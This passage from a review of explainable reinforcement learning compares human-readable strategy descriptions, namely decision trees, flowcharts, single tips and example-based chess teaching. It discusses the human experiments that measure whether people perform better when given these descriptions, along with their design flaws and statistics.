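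The tree's tests also had no meaning for a player. A neural network had compressed the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, so the tree checks, for example, whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can trace the path and predict the action by comparing numbers, without learning anything about how to play Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning. It is also unclear whether participants used the tree shown in the paper. The questions given to participants list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the worked example follows a path through features 13, 7 and 11 with thresholds of about 20 or less.

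Ratings are the easiest of the three measures to collect but the hardest to interpret. In the study by Lage and colleagues, ratings of difficulty rose and fell with response time, which suggests that people know when a text is slowing them down. But the recruits earned more per hour if they finished quickly, so they may have disliked whatever slowed them down. Accuracy did not follow this pattern. In the experiment with 231 people described earlier, participants preferred a text to the tree even though the text led them to make worse predictions.

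Trust is an even weaker sign of understanding. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses an earlier experiment in which robots' explanations raised people's trust, and notes that they may not have understood the robots any better. Its own study of 90 people measured prediction and satisfaction separately, so it could reveal a conflict between them. If the two scores conflict for a strategy that people will carry out, the prediction score is the better guide, though people may not use a strategy they dislike.

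### Choosing among five candidates

The usual way to compare candidates is to plot return against complexity. The plot should show return rather than agreement with the expert, unless the reader wants to predict the expert's actions. For example, in a lunar-lander test by Qian and colleagues, a decision tree agreed with the expert in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the expert's return and the regression earned 198%.

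Suppose an expert earns 100 points over a run of ten decisions, and a designer has five candidates. All the numbers are invented. The last two columns use the formula from the 12-question example, on the assumption that a run with any slip earns 60 points:

| Candidate | Leaves | Questions per decision | Return if followed exactly | Return with 1% slips | Return with 3% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
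| A: two rules and a default | 3 | 1.6 | 68 | 66.8 | 64.9 |
| B: long rule list | 6 | 3.8 | 84 | 76.4 | 67.5 |
| C: balanced tree | 8 | 3.0 | 82 | 76.3 | 68.8 |
| D: larger tree | 20 | 4.5 | 93 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
| E: unpruned tree | 300 | 8.9 | 97 | 75.1 | 62.5 |

If the horizontal axis shows the number of leaves, C can be ruled out because B has fewer leaves and a higher return. If it shows questions per decision, C remains a candidate because it needs fewer questions than B. This illustrates Lipton's distinction, since B is easier to memorise but C is quicker to use with the text at hand.

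A designer can then choose a point by setting a limit on one axis. If people can remember at most ten leaves, B is the best choice. If the strategy must earn at least 90 points, D is the simplest option. Without a natural limit, the designer can compare slopes along the curve. Going from A to B adds 16 points and 3 leaves, and going from B to D adds 9 points and 14 leaves. Few people would want E, because going from D to E adds only 4 points and 280 leaves.

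The slip columns combine both axes in one estimate. At a slip rate of 1%, D is clearly the best and E falls behind B and C. At 3%, B, C and D are within 1.4 points of each other. The designer can estimate the slip rate from a small prediction test. If readers predict 90% of actions correctly on paths of three questions, the rate per question is 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%. Readers take this test in calm conditions with the text in view, so they would probably slip more often in real use.

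Small differences in return may also be noise. If returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 4 points, so the 2-point gap between B and C is too small to distinguish from noise. To measure that gap with a standard error of 1 point, the designer would need 3,200 runs of each. Because there is also uncertainty about slips, it makes more sense to test C and D with people than to choose a winner from the table, and to include B if people will have to memorise the strategy.

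### Whether a readable policy has to earn less

The curve in this example rises all the way, which suggests that readability always costs some return. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that for one family of tasks it doesn't, if depth is the measure of complexity. Their mazes are open spaces with k rectangular obstacles, and the player moves up, down, left or right towards a goal. The proof constructs an optimal policy as follows:

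1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from every corner, meaning every point where two lines cross.
3. From any position, head for the corner of the current cell with the smallest total of two distances, from the player to the corner and from the corner to the goal.
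4. Continue from corner to corner until the goal.

This is optimal because some shortest route always leaves a cell through one of its corners. The player can move freely inside a cell, and distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, so a route can pass through a suitable corner without getting longer.

A tree can carry out the policy with few questions. It finds the player's column by repeatedly halving the possibilities, finds the row in the same way, and then compares the four corners. With ten obstacles there are up to 22 columns and 22 rows, so this takes about 13 questions. In d dimensions the depth is at most on the order of log k + 2ᵈ, because a cell can have 2ᵈ corners. The player needs the full tree only once, because each later move follows directly from the last.

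Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. With ten obstacles there can be 484 cells, and even two leaves per cell would make nearly 1,000. The questions are also harder than those in the petrol tree. Suppose a player is in the cell with corners at (1, −1) and (3, −3), which are 12 and 9 steps from the goal. The player chooses between these two corners by checking whether x − y is at most 2.5, but can't tell from that question why the choice depends on it. Bashir and colleagues similarly doubt that deep trees with weighted sums are readable when a task has many features. In ten dimensions, a cell has up to 1,024 corners to compare.

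But the idea behind the policy is simple. Someone with a map showing the distance from each corner to the goal could follow it after a minute's explanation, without seeing the tree, so the number of leaves overstates the difficulty for them. The depth, meanwhile, understates how hard the tree is to memorise.

Some of the disagreement goes away if we look at the best possible return for each size. Let J*(n) be the highest return of any tree with at most n leaves and a given vocabulary. J*(n) never falls as n grows, and it stops rising at the size of the smallest optimal tree, which is four leaves for the petrol drive. Any tree with fewer leaves than that has a lower return.

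Measured curves don't always follow this pattern. Kohler and colleagues found that policies had to be below a certain complexity to solve Pong. Since the best possible return can't fall as the size limit rises, the larger policies must have failed because they were harder to fit. On the lunar lander, they could simplify policies up to a point without losing return. The curve should have a similar flat stretch for most tasks with a finite optimal tree, but this helps people only if the stretch begins at a size they can manage.

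## Testing whether people do better

A designer who has narrowed the choice to a few descriptions still doesn't know how often real users will make mistakes following them. Only a trial can measure J(h̃), the return people earn when they try to follow a description h, and a badly designed trial can give the wrong answer.

Practice alone improves people's scores. In a kitchen game described below, 24% of the players who received no help had found the optimal policy by their third round. If every player had received a strategy description, researchers might have credited it with those successes too. A trial therefore needs a control group that plays just as much without the description, and researchers should assign players to the groups at random.

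Researchers should also measure how closely people follow the strategy, separately from how well they perform. Low scores among people who follow it closely suggest a fault in the strategy, while low scores among people who depart from it suggest that they misunderstood it or didn't believe it. Researchers should pay both groups for the same thing, because payment affects what people try to do.

A final test without the description shows whether people have learned the strategy or were only following the text. This matters more for chess, where players can't consult the description during a game, than for choosing a mortgage, where people can refer to it as they decide.

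### Four experiments with flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues tested the flowcharts they had made from AI-Interpret's formulas in four online experiments with the monkey game. Each of the first three experiments covered one version of the game. The researchers randomly assigned participants to play ten test rounds with or without the flowchart.

To measure how closely people followed the strategy, the researchers calculated the share of each participant's looks that the flowchart allowed. If a participant made fewer looks than the strategy does on average, the missing ones counted as mistakes. The researchers scored participants' results as they had scored the formulas, by taking the expected total on the best path at the moment the participant stopped looking and subtracting the cost of the looks. This score leaves out the luck of what the monkey finds on the way up, and it assumes that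 the participant then chooses that path.

The medians were:

| Version | People analysed | Agreement without chart | Agreement with chart | Score without chart | Score with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 157 | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| Decreasing | 146 | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| Constant | 119 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.00 | 6.20 |

Agreement rose significantly in all three versions (p < 0.001). Scores rose significantly in the increasing and constant versions (p < 0.001), but not in the decreasing one (p = 0.14). Many people still followed the charts loosely. In the increasing version, 48% of chart users had agreement above 80%, compared with 9% of the control group. In the constant version, the figures were 25% and 0%.

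People had little to learn from the chart in the decreasing version, because they tend to look at the nearest rewards first anyway, which is the right strategy there. The experiment was also too small to settle the question. The average scores differed by 1.27 points, but individual scores had a standard deviation of almost 8. The researchers would have needed about 600 people in each group, instead of about 70, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 4 points.

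In the constant version, the improvement is the effect of a guided flowchart on people who had already shown that they could handle its questions. Before the test, both groups practised the kinds of question in the flowchart until they had answered each at least 15 times, with an accuracy of at least 75%. During the test, a program led the flowchart group through the chart one question at a time. The researchers also excluded 30 of the 149 recruits for needing four or more attempts at a quiz. Sessions averaged 51 minutes, compared with 8 to 10 in the other two experiments.

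The fourth experiment, with 440 people in the analysis, compared the charts with performance feedback in all three versions. After each round, the feedback group learned whether the monkey's first move had been on the best path. If it hadn't, they had to wait, and the wait was longer when they had lost more points. Across the three versions, median agreement was 49.8% with the charts and 34.9% with feedback, and median scores were 20.10 and 14.25. Scores were significantly higher with the charts in the increasing and constant versions, but there was no detectable difference in the decreasing one (p = 0.94). This time the constant version's chart was an ordinary static one and the training was short, so the chart's benefit did not depend entirely on the guided procedure.

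Feedback of this kind was a weak comparison for the charts, though, because it covered where people should have climbed, and the difficult part of the game is deciding where to look. It also seems to have been based on the paths' actual rewards, including rewards the player hadn't seen, so someone who had planned well but been unlucky could be penalised. A tutor who commented on each look would have been a stronger comparison.

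### Where the points went

We can use the average scores to split the shortfall from the optimum into the two parts introduced earlier. The first is the return lost by simplifying the expert, J(π*) − J(h). The second is the return lost when people use the simplified strategy, J(h) − J(h̃).

| | Increasing | Decreasing | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 39.97 | 30.14 | 9.33 |
| Flowchart, followed exactly | 39.17 | 28.47 | 7.03 |
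| People with the flowchart | 34.47 | 24.02 | 5.95 |
| People without it | 28.41 | 22.75 | 4.17 |
| Lost by simplifying | 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.30 |
| Lost in use | 4.70 | 4.45 | 1.08 |

How people applied the formula accounted for 85% of the shortfall in the increasing version and 73% in the decreasing version. A more faithful formula could have added at most 0.80 points in the increasing version and 1.67 in the decreasing one, even if people had followed it as well as they followed the simpler formula. Better wording or training could have added more than 4 points in each version.

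In the constant version, only 32% of the shortfall arose when people used the strategy. The careful preparation probably helped. Chart users agreed with the strategy 59% of the time on average, yet they lost only about one point, so many of their departures from it must have been harmless, and some may have improved on it. Since most of the shortfall arose before use, the formula itself deserved more work. AI-Interpret had used smaller records to find formulas that earned more on average, though people might have found some of them harder to follow.

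With groups of this size, the losses in use have margins of error of about 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7 points. These margins are too small to change which part of each shortfall is larger.

Scores also varied widely between people. In the increasing version, the median chart user scored 36.80, only 2.37 points below the flowchart's own return, but a minority with very low scores pulled the average down to 34.47. If those people hardly used the chart, or misread it from the start, checking early on that they could use it would help more than shortening it.

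### What the chart users earned money for

Skirzyński and colleagues told the chart users to follow the chart and paid them according to how closely they did so. They told the control group to score as highly as possible in their own way and paid them for their scores. The differences in agreement therefore partly reflect the groups' different goals. The scores are more convincing evidence, because the control group had a more direct reason to maximise them and still did worse in two of the three versions.

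Paying players for agreement can also discourage them from improving on the strategy. In the decreasing version, a player who sensibly stops after finding a 48 at the first location gets an agreement of 33%, because the formula counts one correct look and two missing ones, while a player who spends another $2 on useless information gets 100%. Some of the loss in use may therefore come from people who saw how to improve the strategy but followed it anyway.

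People had the charts in every test round, so the experiments measure how well they do with a chart but don't test what they learn from it. The rule for the increasing version (looking at the ends until a 48 turns up) is short enough for most people to remember, but a round without the chart would have tested whether they did.

In the first, second and fourth experiments, the researchers also excluded everyone who made no looks in the test rounds, because they had probably rushed through without trying. That is reasonable, but someone overwhelmed by the chart might also make no looks, and excluding them would hide the kind of harm that the cognitive window predicts.

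In 2022, Becker and colleagues used the step-by-step instructions described earlier to address the tedium of the flowcharts. In their first experiment, people found such instructions easier to understand than flowcharts. In their second, automatically generated instructions significantly improved people's choices in planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage. Both tasks had the same underlying structure as the monkey game, so these results show that the approach works on other subjects, but not that it works for a different kind of problem.

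### Finding the most useful single rule

A flowchart covers the whole task, including the parts people already do well. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) looked instead for the one rule that would most improve what people already do. Like VIPER, which Osbert Bastani had also worked on, their method weighs decisions by their value.

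A tip has the form "if ψ is true, take action a", where ψ is a predicate, and people keep their own policy everywhere else. The best tip is the one that would lead to the highest return if people adopted it. Trying every candidate on real people would be too expensive, so the researchers estimate the gain from recorded games that people played without tips:

gain(tip) ≈ average over games of Σₜ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ′) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

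Here aₜ is the person's action, and aₜ′ is the action they would have taken with the tip. The two differ only where the tip applies. The estimate comes from applying the performance difference lemma to people with and without the tip and subtracting one result from the other. It assumes that the tip hardly changes which states people reach.

In the petrol drive, the estimate can overstate a tip's gain. Suppose a driver buys only when the tank is empty, and the candidate tip is "buy in town 1 if petrol is cheap". The estimated gain is €3.75 a trip, this driver's entire shortfall from the optimum. But a driver who follows the tip and changes nothing else gains only €2.50. The other €1.25 comes from buying cheap petrol in town 2 with some still in the tank, a situation this driver never faced before using the tip. Because Q* assumes perfect decisions after the tip, the estimate includes gains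 that people get only if they work out the rest of the strategy themselves.

### A kitchen without a chef

The researchers tested their tips in a computer game about a kitchen that has to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then put it on a plate. The player assigns these jobs to three virtual workers, whose speeds the player discovers only by trying them out:

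| Time steps needed | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The hard decisions arise when a worker is free but the only available job is one they do slowly. The player can assign it anyway or leave the worker idle until a more suitable job comes up. With the full staff, the optimal policy takes 20 steps.

In the easier experiment, 1,317 people played three rounds with the full staff. In the harder one, 1,011 people played two such rounds and then four without the chef, for which the optimum is 34 steps. Chance placed each player in one of four groups. One group received no tip in the rounds under test, and the others saw a tip from one of these sources:

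| Source | Full staff | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Earlier players' votes | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Frequent decisions of the optimal policy | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

All players earned bonuses for speed, so unlike in the flowchart experiments, the groups had the same incentives.

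The tips with the highest estimated gain worked best in both experiments. With the full staff, players who saw one of these tips finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average, and 35% of them reached the optimum, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, they averaged 37.1 steps, and 19% reached the optimum, compared with less than 1% in every other group. The control group needed all four rounds to become as fast as these players were in their first.

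The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" made people slower than no tip at all, although the optimal policy does have the sous-chef plate twice. Plating comes late in the game, when the player can no longer change much, and cooking was the bottleneck. A method that selects tips only by how often they agree with the expert can easily pick one like this. The earlier players' tip still helped compared with no tip, although it was only partly right, since the server does have to cook but once is not enough.

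One weakness of the harder experiment is that the researchers analysed only 1,011 of the 1,400 people they recruited. If frustration made players leave some groups more often than others, this would distort the comparison, though it could hardly explain the gap between 19% and less than 1%.

### Following a tip and outgrowing it

More people followed "Server should cook once" than "Server should cook twice", but the control group had the server cook once about as often without any advice, so the difference doesn't mean the first tip had more influence. The second tip was better but harder to believe, because the server is the slowest cook in the kitchen and players had just learned in two rounds with a chef never to give the server any cooking.

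Over the four rounds, the share of players who followed the better tip more than doubled, and a trial with only one round would have missed most of the benefit. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes one player as saying "I ignored the tip at first, but later I used the tip". Another player tried it twice, did badly both times, and ignored it in the last round.

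Players who saw "Server should cook twice" also learned parts of the optimal policy that the tip didn't mention. Over time, they more often had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, and less often had the server cook only once. Players who saw the tip about plating learned to do what it recommended and little else. In the petrol example, the first group is like a driver who buys cheap petrol in town 1 and then realises that the same thing makes sense in town 2. However, the tip stayed available until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have kept their new habits without it.

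Persuasion might help if people ignore the tip because they don't believe it. In a follow-up experiment with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players to follow the better tip during the first two rounds without the chef. They told others that successful players followed it, and did both for a third group. In the last round, after these incentives had ended, the share of players following the tip was 18 percentage points higher in the paid group than among players given only the tip, but the paid group was only 0.4 steps faster on average. In the group that received both incentives, the share was 13 points higher and the average time was almost the same. The researchers conclude that people ignore the tip partly because they don't know how to fit it into the rest of their play.

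However, the averages may understate the effect of following the tip. If payment changed the behaviour of only 18 people in every 100, and they account for the whole gain, each became about 2.2 steps faster. That would be a large improvement in a game where tip users were about three steps from the optimum. The same calculation for the group with both measures gives a gain of less than 0.1 steps. Both estimates have a standard error of more than one step, so we can't tell from the experiment whether persuading a reluctant player to follow the tip helps them a lot or hardly at all.

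### Teaching grandmasters without a stated rule

Some strategies may be impossible to put into a sentence. A teacher can instead show examples and let the learner find what they have in common. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

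The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for directions, which they call concepts, that separate the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, the student, on positions where the concept applied and tested it on others. A version was a suitable student only if it chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions, and the researchers rejected 97.6% of the concepts because no such version existed. They then removed concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

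Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

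Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But given those counts, the usual standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the result is less certain than the published standard error implies.

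A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They did use a control for the machine student, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept. Showing random positions to a second group of grandmasters would have answered the objection, but few people are qualified to take part.

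The puzzles also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who found a different move of equal strength would have got no credit. Nobody played the positions out to see whether the new ideas won more games. Since no rule exists in words, nobody can check what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues offer their own descriptions of some of the concepts, but warn that these may not capture everything.

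Go players have learned from a machine's examples on a much larger scale. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for its own. He says top players now study the new patterns and use them in competitions. This shows that experts can adopt a machine's ideas without a written rule, but it doesn't measure how much each idea improved their play.

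### Passing a strategy from person to person

People who have learned a strategy should be able to use it without the machine, and perhaps teach it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. A cautious player could collect up to 200 points per move, or 2,000 in total. The optimal strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 to reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650.

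The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had learned the optimal strategy by trial and error. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, copied the moves, and tried the same networks themselves. They then solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

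This design meets most of the conditions for a sound trial. The populations without programs serve as a control group. The researchers ranked players for bonuses only against others of the same generation and condition, and scored them on new problems with no demonstration in view.

Only one of the 600 people in the control populations discovered the optimal strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 populations that had started with programs. People who could learn directly from a program scored about 405 points more on average than people in the control populations. Three generations later, among people who had never seen a program play, the advantage had fallen to about 229 points.

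Some of this loss might be avoidable. Players wrote down their strategies, but the next generation never saw these notes and had to work out the rule from examples. In the populations with programs, 30% to 50% of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Giving some populations the rule in writing would show whether words preserve a strategy better than examples do, or whether people need both.

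Brinkmann and colleagues also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which always taking the largest immediate reward beat always taking a loss, so players who copied the loss-taking strategy rarely saw it fail. In pilot studies, people discovered simpler strategies on their own and could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers needed several attempts to find the final task, which lies between these extremes.
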